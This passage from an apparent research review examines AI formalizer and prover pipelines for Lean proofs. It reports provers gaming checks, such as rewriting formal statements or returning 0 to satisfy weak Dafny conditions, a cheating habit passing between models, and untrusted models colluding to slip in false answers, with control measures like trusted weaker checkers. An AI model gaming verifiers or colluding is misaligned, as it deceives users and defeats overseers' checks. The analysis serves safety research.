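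Guo and colleagues train their formalizer without any influence from the prover. The formalizer revises each statement until it passes the compiler and both judges, then trains on its successes. This removes the direct reward for provability, but the formalizer can still learn to satisfy the judges with unfaithful statements.

### Keeping only the statements that get proved

Provability can influence training even when nobody rewards it, because developers often discard statements that have no proof. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of about 800,000 Lean problems built this way, using the Goedel project's formalizer and its 32-billion-parameter prover, which belong to the same family. The formalizer translates a problem into Lean. A model then translates the Lean statement back into ordinary language, and the pipeline discards the statement if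 this translation doesn't match the original problem. The prover makes two attempts to prove each remaining statement, and the pipeline keeps the statement if either succeeds.

Suppose 5% of the statements reaching the prover are altered. With the invented proof rates from before, a faithful statement has a 51% chance of being proved in two attempts (1 − 0.7²), and an altered one has a 99% chance. Altered statements then make up about 9% of the collection, almost double their original share. If the prover has only a 3% chance of proving a faithful statement on each attempt, altered statements make up about 47%. The filter ensures that every proof is valid, but it also increases the share of mistakes that make statements easier to prove.

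Leang and colleagues used their collection to train a prover. The proofs are valid, so the prover doesn't learn false mathematics, but it does practice proving the kinds of loose statement that the Goedel formalizer tends to write. If a developer trained the next formalizer on the surviving statements, it would learn to write more of them. Each repetition of this cycle could make the two models fit each other better, without either choosing to cooperate.

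The pipeline also asks language models for simpler versions of problems it failed on. This is harmless in training data, because the problem and its formal statement change together. In a system that answers users' questions, the same step would produce a misformalization.

A single model can also learn both jobs. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a model with 560 billion parameters that learns to formalize problems, sketch proofs and complete them. To improve the odds of finding a proof when generating training data, the team tries different formal statements of the same problem. If one of those statements is loose, it is probably the one that gets proved. But the examples that teach the model to formalize only have to pass a compiler check and a meaning check, so selecting for provable statements directly affects only the proof examples.

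### Provers that learn to change or exploit the statement

The evidence of drift is clearer on the prover's side. In *GAR*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a prover together with a model that writes new problems, while a fixed formalizer translated the problems into Lean. The problem writer received a higher reward when fewer of the prover's 16 attempts succeeded, provided that at least one did. This reward favored harder problems, whereas the concern about formalizers is that training will favor easier ones.

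The prover, however, could rewrite the formal statement while working on the proof. Without a penalty for this, the share of statements it altered in at least one of 16 attempts rose from 43% to 74% in four training steps, while with a penalty it stayed below 40%. The penalty took away only half of the prover's reward because Wang and colleagues worried that a complete ban would also suppress useful self-correction.

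Locking the statement prevents this kind of rewriting, but a prover can still learn to exploit a locked statement that is already loose. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports an example from verified programming. In the language Dafny, a program comes with formal conditions on its result, which a verifier checks. The thesis describes training a small Qwen model to write such programs from conditions that AI had translated from ordinary programming problems. The model received no reward if it changed the conditions.

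The model's average reward on unseen problems rose from 0.02 to 0.58, but some of that gain came from weak conditions. In one task, about packing cowbells, the conditions required only that the answer not be negative. The model learned to return 0, and the verifier accepted it. This is effectively an accepted false answer, and it required only a careless translation and a reward for passing the check. The diagnosis is based on five tasks logged during the training run, so it doesn't show how common the problem was.

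To address this, the thesis used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate every task and kept 1,149 of 2,334. Not all the discarded tasks were mistranslations, because the filter also removed tasks that were too easy or gave away their solution. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) instead lets an audit of the submitted program overrule the verifier. It doesn't audit the model's reasoning, on the grounds that penalising reasoning that reveals cheating teaches models to hide it.

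### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A good enough judge could stop the effects described so far, because they all depend on the content of the formal statement. Subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data with no visible connection to it, would be harder to stop.

Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025, in student models that picked up a teacher model's preference by training on its number sequences. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the teacher got its preference from a prompt, such as a statement that it was obsessed with cats.

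Cloud and colleagues' explanation assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights. Training the student to imitate the teacher's output on any subject then tends to move its weights toward the teacher's, which passes on other traits too. In their experiments, the preference passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a more specific explanation, in which the trait corresponds to a direction in the teacher's internal activity and the student learns that direction because it helps to predict the teacher's output. Parts of the direction are specific to one model, which would explain why the effect is weaker between different models.

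Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría independently reproduced the effect in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), but it varied with the preference and the model. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student whose teacher had no such preference. But Qwen students became *less* likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals, and another model, Ministral, barely changed.

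The models don't have to share a base, as Tang and colleagues showed with Pythia and OLMo, but sharing one can make a large difference. When Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same numbers from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats, the Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers and the Llama student in a few percent. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for students from the teacher's own model in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each next word. They also saw the effect when they trained all of a model's weights, so it isn't only an artifact of LoRA, which uses less compute by training a small add-on.

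A liking for cats is far from a habit of exploiting loose statements. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, come closer by testing more complicated traits in students with the same base as the teacher:

- A student that trained on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58% of its games, compared with 11% for the original model.
- A teacher answered in French only if the question contained a female name. Students that trained on its number sequences did so for 24% of such questions, and never for other questions.
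- A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60% after it trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A student with a different base, Nemotron, gained essentially nothing.

The students in the chess and French experiments learned the teacher's probabilities as well as the numbers it chose. When trained on the chosen numbers alone, students still picked up the French habit, but this took 50 times as much data and the habit peaked at 17%. Dubiński and colleagues describe their results as an existence proof in somewhat artificial conditions.

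### A formalizer that learns from its sibling

Suppose a prover developed a habit of cheating during training, and a developer trains a formalizer with the same base model on Lean statements the prover wrote. Even if the developer checks every statement and finds them all faithful, the chess result suggests that the habit could pass to the formalizer. The French result suggests that the habit might appear only under certain conditions, in which case ordinary tests could easily miss it.

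But subliminal learning can copy a habit only if the prover already has it, so it doesn't explain how the habit first arises. The formalizer also wouldn't learn from it which question to falsify, and the two systems couldn't use it to exchange messages about a particular problem. The copied habit may even be useless to the formalizer, since exploiting loose statements is a different skill from writing them. A more general trait, such as a tendency to get proofs accepted by any means, could affect both jobs. No published experiment seems to have tested any of this with formal statements or proofs.

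The risk also depends on where the training data came from. The Goedel formalizer first learned from statements by Claude, which has a different base model, so the number experiments suggest any transfer would be weak. The LongCat team repeatedly trains its model on its own formalizations and proofs. The model can't pick up a new trait from an unchanged copy of itself, but reinforcement learning between rounds could introduce one, and the next round of data could then carry it into both roles.

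A developer could test for this by training two formalizers on the same statements, one that shares the teacher's base model and one that doesn't, and comparing each with a control trained on statements from a version of the teacher without the habit. If both formalizers pick up the habit, the statements probably contain something that teaches it, and a better filter might help. If only the one that shares the teacher's base picks it up, filtering probably won't be enough, and the developer would do better to change the teacher or the base model.

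## How far do different model families fail independently?

An honest prover can protect the system from a careless formalizer if the prover receives the original question along with the Lean statement. If the statement doesn't match the prover's understanding of the question, the prover reports the mismatch and the system discards the statement. In the candy problem, a formalizer that overlooks "each child gets 4" does no harm as long as the prover notices the phrase. A false answer gets through only if the prover also misreads the question in a way that fits the statement.

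Developers have a reason to take the prover from a different model family than the formalizer even if they don't suspect collusion, because unrelated mistakes would rarely coincide. But the two models' mistakes are usually related, and using a prover from another developer reduces that correlation less than one might hope.

### Hard questions are hard for everyone

Engineers who build safety-critical software faced this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and the system compares their outputs or takes a vote. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why such programs tend to fail together even if the teams never speak to each other.

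Their argument works just as well for readers. Let θ(x) be the chance that a reader misreads question x. It is high for tricky questions and low for plain ones. Two readers of the same kind who work separately both misread x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all questions gives

```
P(both misread) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)
```

The second equality is the definition of variance, rearranged. The first term, the squared average failure rate, is the probability that both readers would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between questions, and it is positive unless all questions are equally hard. If one reader has misread a question, that question is probably hard, so the other reader has probably misread it too.

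Copies of a language model sample their words separately, but their errors can still be strongly correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. Across questions, the errors in single estimates by two copies of a model correlated at 0.91. When measured against the average for the same question, the two copies' errors were essentially uncorrelated (between −0.01 and 0.03).

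Readers of different kinds, A and B, have different difficulty functions. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the result to cover them:

```
P(both misread) = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)
```

The covariance is positive if A and B tend to find the same questions hard, and negative if each is good at what the other finds hard. A negative covariance would make the pair safer than if A and B failed independently. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains both results and warns that nobody could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application.

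Some invented numbers show how large these terms can be. Say that 10% of questions are hard and a system misreads 82% of those, but only 2% of the rest. Its average failure rate is 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 10%. Two systems that find the same questions hard both fail on

```
0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 0.0676
```

or 6.8% of questions, compared with 1% under independence. If they share only half of their hard questions, then 5% of questions are hard for both, 10% are hard for one of them, and 85% are easy for both:

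```
0.05 × 0.82² + 0.10 × 0.82 × 0.02 + 0.85 × 0.02² = 0.0356
```

| Share of hard questions in common | Both misread | Chance that the prover misreads a question the formalizer has misread |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.8% | 68% |
| Half | 3.6% | 36% |
| One in ten (what chance would give) | 1.0% | 10% |
| None | 0.4% | 4% |

In the top row, a prover that reads nine questions in ten correctly would still catch only about a third of the formalizer's mistakes.

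Lin and colleagues' two AI judges provide real figures for Lean statements. Both judges approved 17 of the 225 statements that Lean had shown to be wrong, and they disagreed on another 21. If each judge had missed errors at the same overall rate but independently of the other, both would have missed at most three or four of the same statements. A judge missed about 62% of the statements the other missed, which is close to the top row of the table. These figures cover only one pair of judges and one kind of error, but the task is nearly the same as a second reader's.

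The algebra that Tan and colleagues used for page titles applies here. Averaged over the two models, same-model pairs misread together at least as often as the mixed pair. But a mixed pair can still be worse than two copies of the better model. Suppose 10% of questions are hard, and a careful model misreads 20% of those and 1% of the others, or 2.9% overall. Two copies of it both fail on 0.41% of questions. If its partner misreads 20% of all questions, regardless of which are hard, the two fail together on 0.2 × 2.9% = 0.58%. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a very different partner can be so much less reliable that the difference doesn't make up for it.

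Improving both systems doesn't remove the problem either. In a contrived example from the same review, an average program fails on 0.58% of inputs, and two randomly chosen programs both fail on 0.37%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.003%, about a hundred times less. The square of the average failure rate shrinks quickly as systems improve, but the variance in failure rate across inputs may not, because the few remaining failures tend to cluster on the hardest inputs.

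### From 27 students to 48 AI programs

Knight and Leveson (1986) ran the classic test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program for a simple anti-missile system, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. Each version passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs.

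Six programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs, judging by the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report. They failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

Students at different universities still made the same mistakes. For example, the program had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line. More than one student checked whether the angle at one of the points was zero but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, which is what the variance term describes. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped them debug.

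Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to 23 AI models in five coding-agent systems, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and had each model write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 configurations, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. Across a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115 if their failures were independent.

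Switching to another agent system reduced shared failures only a little. Among pairs of programs that each had at least one failure, 34 of 52 pairs from the same system (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different systems (55%). The systems correspond roughly to developers, though Google's models appeared in two of them.

Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is larger if the triangle they form has an obtuse angle. A formalizer can make a similar mistake by writing down a familiar concept that usually matches the intended one.

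Combining programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible trio, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. By a rough calculation from their figures, the average would have been below one if the programs had failed independently. The worst trio failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program, so voting removed mistakes peculiar to one program much better than it removed shared ones.

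These results carry over to formalization better than most, because writing a program from a specification and writing a Lean statement from a question both turn ordinary language into something exact. But both experiments used a single specification with a few traps, and a different one might have produced much more or much less overlap.

### What a second model adds

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems, using five programming languages and three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and had groups of the remaining ones vote. They then compared the resulting gain in reliability with the gain the same programs would have achieved if they had failed independently.

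Trios of programs from a single model achieved 0.27 of the possible gain, while trios from more than one model achieved 0.44. With five programs, the figures were 0.24 and 0.44, so adding programs from the same model did not raise the share achieved. All twelve models benefited more from other models' programs than from more of their own. Mixing programming languages raised the share from 0.37 to 0.44, but mixing prompts raised it only from 0.41 to 0.44. If a formalizer and a prover are the same model with different instructions, the instructions alone therefore seem to do little to make their mistakes independent.

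The 0.44 figure is for groups that mix models, not necessarily families. A group counted as mixed if it contained at least two models, so two of the programs in a mixed trio could come from the same model. Some of the models are also closely related, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder. Three unrelated models might do better. The least correlated pair in the study, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain in groups of three.

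Programs overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs at the limits of what a problem allows, and using a different model helped more there. Lean's traps are often edge cases too, like the zero in the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem or the empty set in the theorem about maximums. However, Nogueira and colleagues' measure of overlap grows with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones, so some of the apparent increase is an artifact of the number of tests.

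Counting failed tests can also make programs look more different than they are. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, about how values connect on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 patterns, but most had the same underlying fault: they relied on totals such as the size of the grid and ignored how the values were arranged.

A prover that acts as a second reader can veto a statement, whereas these experiments gave each program a vote, and the difference can be large. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a system that accepted only unanimous answers could have accepted wrong ones on at most 1.6%, though it would also have rejected many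 right ones. Related errors make a second reader less useful, but they don't make it harmful in the way a bad vote can be, and its drawback is that it rejects some good statements.

### Do they make the same mistake?

A bad formal statement usually passes only if the formalizer and the prover are wrong in the same way. A prover that makes a different mistake may still object to the statement. If the formalizer drops "each child gets 4" and the prover misreads 12 candies as 21, the prover will report a mismatch, although for the wrong reason.

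*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this question, used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

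They then used a regression to separate the effects of a shared developer, a shared architecture and accuracy. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by another 7.6. On Helm, where the architecture of many models isn't public, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy had a much larger effect there. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy.

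So a developer that replaces a weak prover with a strong one from another company might get more overlap when both systems are wrong, even though the strong prover is wrong less often. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern in code, where stronger models had more distinctive failures, but they measured which tests the models' programs failed, while the other study measured which wrong answer the models gave. Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key may also contribute to the measured overlap. When the key is wrong, two models that give the right answer will both be marked wrong, and this will happen most often to accurate models. In the study of Fermi questions, an audit flagged 5.5% of the answers as possible mistakes, but removing them changed the models' average errors by only 5.3%.

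These rates don't transfer directly to Lean statements, because a question with four options has only three wrong answers, while a statement can be wrong in many more ways. But some mistakes are much more likely than others. In the Colombian legal questions, the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If a formalizer and a prover both misread 3.6% of questions, as in the invented example, errors would get through on 2.2% of questions at 60% agreement and 3.1% at 87% agreement.

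Other studies disagree about how much family matters. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 models from eight families on questions about images and found that together they were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5–6.5% of questions, related models shared a mistake and outvoted the best model, which was right. Combining votes within each family before combining them across families raised accuracy on those questions by 18 to 26 percentage points.

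*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found that errors were not distinguishably more alike between models from the same family than between models from different families. Errors correlated at 0.59 between different models, compared with 0.91 between copies of one model. At a correlation of 0.59, estimates from 30 different models are worth about 1.65 independent estimates. As with the page titles in Tan and colleagues' quiz, using the same model mattered much more than having a common origin.

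### What a family label leaves out

Choosing a prover from a different developer does not ensure that it will make different mistakes from the formalizer, partly because the public record of how models are related is incomplete. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a Google model, text-unicorn, and a model from the company Writer, palmyra-x-v3, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. For comparison, two Meta models, one of them based on the other, agreed 97% of the time.

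Distillation often links models from different families, even when developers disclose it. For example, the Goedel formalizer learned from formal statements written by Claude, so a Claude prover might share some of the formalizer's habits even though their base models differ.

Researchers define model families differently. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* treats a base Llama model and its instruction-trained version as members of different families because the two often behave very differently. Under the definition used here, they belong to the same family. A comparison of "same-family" and "mixed" pairs can give different results depending on which definition a study uses.

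Models with no direct link still learn from much the same text. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 questions that had already been settled, and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. Spiro suggests that the causes may be overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures, but the study can't separate them. The figure overstates how much the models share misconceptions, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. For example, if three forecasters correctly gave every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors would be perfectly correlated.

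Whether two models share a fault can depend more on how they were trained than on who trained them. The general-purpose models in *FaithformBench* came from four developers, but they turned false claims into true statements less often than the specialised formalizers did. Among the specialised formalizers, those that were better at formalizing correct steps made this error more often. Two specialised systems from different developers could therefore share the fault, while a general-purpose model from either developer might not have it.

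Sometimes models fail together because the question itself is ambiguous. Ron and colleagues found, for example, that a specification allowed two ways of comparing angles that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but give different results when the computer rounds. Changing the model can't remove such an ambiguity, but two models may resolve it differently and so reveal it.

Defective questions will probably account for a larger share of the problems as formalizers improve. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a judge model checked Lean statements that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had written for textbook results. Reviewers examined the statements the judge rejected and confirmed real errors in 0.5% of GPT-6 Astra's compiling statements and 1.4% of Claude's. These figures are lower bounds because nobody reviewed the statements the judge accepted. Another 50 rejections had other causes, and in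 18 of those the source statement was at least part of the cause. A formalizer has to repair a defective question somehow, and a prover from any family may default to the same repair, whether or not it matches what the person who asked meant.

It makes more sense to measure how much two particular models overlap. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected groups of models by an estimate of how differently the models generate answers, and compared their majority votes with those of equally capable groups. The selected groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The gains were modest on some, such as MMLU-Pro, where wrong answers fell from 9.9 to 9.0 per 100 questions. The largest drop was 4.3 per 100, on Humanity's Last Exam, but there the selected groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered and got slightly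 fewer right.

The direct way to measure how independently a formalizer and a prover fail would be to have both translate the same questions without seeing each other's work, and count how often they make the same mistake. With 1,000 questions and the invented 10% error rate, two systems that found the same questions hard would both err on about 68, and two that shared only half of their hard questions would both err on about 36, a difference that is easy to see. If the error rate were 1% and the proportions stayed the same, the counts would be about 7 and 4, and chance could easily reverse their order. Developers of the best formalizers would need tens of thousands of questions with reliable answers, or a set chosen for its difficulty.

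Changing how the second reader works is another way to get different mistakes. *Theoria* (2026) compares two judges that assess a solution as a whole with a checker that examines each step of the argument as a separate rewrite. At least one of the three erred on 15 problems, but all three erred on only two. For each pair of methods, both failed on between 14% and 36% of the problems where at least one failed. This low overlap is encouraging, but the numbers are small, and methods that rarely fail would overlap even less if they were truly independent.

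### Shared mistakes are not collusion

The formulas so far assume that the two systems work separately, so that once the question is fixed, one system's failure reveals nothing about the other's. Collusion can break that assumption. Let A and B be 1 when the respective system lets an error through and 0 when it doesn't. The general formula then has a third term:

```
P(both err) = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB) + E[Cov(A, B | x)]
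```

The last term measures how much more often the formalizer and prover err together on a *given* question than their separate error rates on that question would predict. A prover that stays silent whenever it recognises a mistake its partner planted adds to this term. An honest prover can also add to it if it reads the formalizer's statement before thinking about the question, because the statement may influence how it understands the question.

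Collusion can also show up in the covariance. If two copies both decide, without exchanging anything, to cheat on certain questions that stand out to them, those questions will have high failure rates for both, which looks the same in a record of failures as a shared blind spot. So a high rate of joint failure doesn't demonstrate collusion, and splitting that rate into its parts doesn't show whether collusion occurred.

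A low rate of joint failure does not rule out collusion. Suppose a developer replaces a prover from the formalizer's family with one from another family, and the rate of joint failure falls from 6.8% to 3.6%. The change helps catch accidental errors. But if the new pair also cheats deliberately on one question in a thousand, the rate rises only to about 3.7%, and no ordinary test would detect the difference. Whether the new pair cheats depends on its aims, its training rewards and how well each system can predict the other, none of which can be inferred from how often the two systems misread the same sentence.

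Shared errors and collusion may even move in opposite directions as models become more accurate. In Kim, Garg and colleagues' data, more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers. In Tan and colleagues' quiz, more accurate models colluded less when a rule forbade it, although that trend depended on the Claude models. Groups of different models also colluded less, because they were worse at guessing each other's page titles. But a pair of models could be bad at guessing titles and still share most of their misunderstandings of mathematics, or the reverse. No published study seems to have measured both risks on the same pairs of models.

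## Can a weaker trusted model, or a person, write the statement?

If developers can't rule out collusion between two capable models, they can replace the formalizer with a weaker trusted model or a person. The prover can stay because the kernel already checks its work. A trusted model too weak to scheme wouldn't collude with the prover, and neither would a person with no stake in the answer. But both make honest mistakes, which an untrusted prover can exploit without help. Replacing the formalizer is worthwhile only if it prevents more false answers than the replacement's extra mistakes allow.

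### How well small formalizers translate

The natural candidates are small models trained specifically to formalize, such as Herald, Kimina-Autoformalizer and StepFun-Formalizer. *Beyond Compilation* tested all three on statements from university textbooks, counting a translation as correct if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged it faithful. The test's verdict matched that of the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 translations by another system. The small formalizers got 10–14% of the statements right. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which only GPT-5.2 judged, each got 83%.

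Most of the small models' failures didn't compile. These leave the user without an answer but can't let a false one through, so the problem is the failures that did compile. By a rough calculation from the published figures, about 60% of Kimina's compiling statements and between a quarter and a third of StepFun's were mistranslations. Many were crude, such as tautologies, conclusions that were just `True`, and conditions that nothing could satisfy. A prover can prove any of these immediately, though a simple filter would catch many of them.

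Other mistakes come from misreading the question. *StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which donuts are sold by the dozen, at $7.49 a dozen, and a customer wants at least 550. She has to buy 46 dozen, for $344.54. Kimina's formalizer wrote a statement in which the number of donuts was a multiple of 12 but each *donut* cost $7.49. The statement also had a type error, so Lean would have rejected it. With that error fixed, it would have been possible to prove the wrong answer, $4,134.48, but not the right one.

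Wu and colleagues trained their formalizer to reason about the question before formalizing it. The larger, 32-billion-parameter version matched human-written reference statements on 40.5% of problems in one benchmark and 26.7% in another. These figures are probably too low, because the matching program recognises only simple equivalences. The training data came from Kimina's formalizer and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a small formalizer isn't necessarily independent of the larger models it is supposed to replace.

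Better tools help a weak formalizer, but they also lead to more bad statements that compile. *Beyond Compilation* gave GPT-5.2 Lean's error messages to revise its work with. Out of 227 statements, the number that compiled rose from 54 to 203, and the number that the judges accepted rose from 45 to 127. The number that compiled but that the judges rejected rose from 9 to 76. Long repair runs were a warning sign, as the judges accepted 83% of the results from runs of one or two steps but only 12% from runs of 19 to 24 steps.

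### From 97% and 70.8% to 34.8%

A formalizer and a prover can do much worse together than their separate success rates suggest. In November 2025, Ospanov and colleagues combined two models that had done well on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems. The formalizer had a reported accuracy of 97% and the prover 70.8%, so together they would solve about 69% of the problems if their failures were independent. The researchers compared the final proofs with the original problems and found that the pair had solved 34.8%.

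One reason was that the 97% figure came from a language model's judgments. Given 128 attempts per problem, Herald got about 97% according to the judge model but only about 66% according to human experts. Kimina's formalizer got about 98% and 89%, respectively. With a single attempt per problem, the judge was stricter than the experts. It passed 59% of Kimina's statements on the test half of the benchmark, while they passed 88%. But if a formalizer can try 128 times, an unreliable judge has 128 chances to approve a wrong statement.

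The other reason was that people had simplified many of the official Lean statements that developers used to test their provers, so a faithful translation gave the prover a harder problem. After Ospanov and colleagues corrected the benchmark, the best pair solved about 70% of the problems, not counting proofs of oversimplified statements. Counting those would have raised the figure to about 74%, so they made up roughly 6% of the pair's proofs. Experts also helped choose which translations went to the prover, so a fully automatic system might do worse.

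These models are from 2025, and today's are much stronger. The drop to 34.8% also comes mostly from missing answers rather than false ones. But to know how safe a weak formalizer is, a developer needs a count of its provable mistakes, and neither published accuracy includes one.

### How likely would collusion have to be?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weak trusted formalizer misformalizes 12% of questions and a strong untrusted one misformalizes 3%. The prover can prove a tenth of these misformalizations, and each time it does, a false answer gets through. The weak formalizer then lets through 1.2% false answers, and the strong one 0.3% if it is honest. If the strong formalizer and the prover collude, a false answer gets through half the time. Let p be the chance that they collude. The weak formalizer is safer when

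```
(1 − p) × 0.3% + p × 50% > 1.2%,   that is,   p > 0.9/49.7 ≈ 1.8%
```

A 1.8% chance is small, and overseers who call a model untrusted may find it hard to promise that the chance is lower. But the threshold depends heavily on the other numbers:

| Change to the assumptions | False answers, weak formalizer | False answers, strong honest formalizer | Weak is safer if the chance of collusion exceeds |
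|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| A stronger prover proves 40% of the weak formalizer's misformalizations | 4.8% | 0.3% | 9% |
| It proves 40% of both formalizers' misformalizations | 4.8% | 1.2% | 7% |
| The weak formalizer misformalizes 60% of questions | 6.0% | 0.3% | 11% |
| It misformalizes 60%, and the prover proves 40% of those | 24% | 0.3% | 48% |

The second row shows that a better prover makes a weak formalizer more dangerous, even if the formalizer doesn't change. The last two rows use Kimina's approximate error rate on university textbooks. At that rate, a weak formalizer looks like a poor choice unless the overseers already think collusion is quite likely.

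A prover can probably prove more than a tenth of misformalizations. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that produced 314 proved statements. One person audited a sample of 45 examples by hand, from which the researchers estimated that only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful. Many of the rest were true but irrelevant, such as a claim that some suitable number exists. If the prover had proved 70% of faithful statements and 10% of unfaithful ones, the formalizer would have had to get about 90% of statements wrong to produce the 43% figure. It seems more likely that the prover could prove far more than 10% of the unfaithful statements.

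The assumption that a colluding pair cheats on half of all questions is also unrealistic, because people would notice. If the pair cheated on one question in a thousand, the strong formalizer would let through at most 0.4% false answers, and the weak one would never let through fewer. But the pair would choose the questions where a false answer did the most damage. The threshold would be 1.8% again if each deliberate false answer did 500 times as much harm as an accidental one, and 9% if it did 100 times as much. The choice therefore depends more on how bad the worst false answer could be than on the average question.

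A strong formalizer from another model family could avoid the trade-off. It would keep the low error rate, and the evidence from page titles suggests that tacit coordination with the prover might be harder. If changing families cut the chance of collusion from 3% to 1%, the strong formalizer would become the safer choice under the original assumptions. But nobody has measured either probability, and the formalizer would still be an untrusted model.

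### Using the weaker model as a checker

The trusted model could also check the strong formalizer's statements instead of writing its own. Suppose it catches 90% of misformalizations, whether accidental or planted. False answers then get through at a rate of 0.03% if the strong formalizer is honest and 5% if it colludes. This is safer than using an unchecked weak formalizer as long as the chance of collusion is below about 24%. If the checker catches only half of the misformalizations, that threshold falls to about 4%. A colluding formalizer would look for mistakes that this checker misses, so the lower catch rate is a better guide than the checker's usual success rate.

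There is some evidence that an older model can do this job, at least with accidental mistakes. *Beyond Compilation* compared its own two judges with LeanScorer, the meaning check from the Mathesis project, running on an older DeepSeek model. LeanScorer accepted 39 translations, and human reviewers agreed with 36 of those decisions. It rejected 20, and the reviewers agreed with only nine, so its main weakness was rejecting good translations.

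That weakness gets worse as formalizers improve. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 10% of faithful statements and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the formalizer's statements are unfaithful, 79% of the checker's rejections are correct. If only 1% are unfaithful, 8% of the rejections are correct, and someone has to look through about 12 rejected statements to find one unfaithful one. This has already happened with GPT-5.2. Reviewers confirmed only four of its 54 rejections of statements written by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A system could discard every rejected statement without reviewing it, but it would leave more questions unanswered, probably including many of the hard ones.

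### Who wrote the statements in the big proofs of 2026

Statements that people wrote don't have to be bad, and the most famous proof of 2026 shows how well they can work. The year's large Lean releases differ a great deal in who wrote the statement and how much a reader has to trust:

| Release | Who wrote the statement | Definitions it needs beyond Mathlib | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Human experts, for Mathlib | None | Experts vetted it |
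| Its generalization to Dirichlet L-functions | The mathematician who released the proof, working with Claude | None | Short enough to read line by line |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Mostly AI, through the definitions | About 5,600 lines | No careful check of the sporadic groups known to Buzzard |
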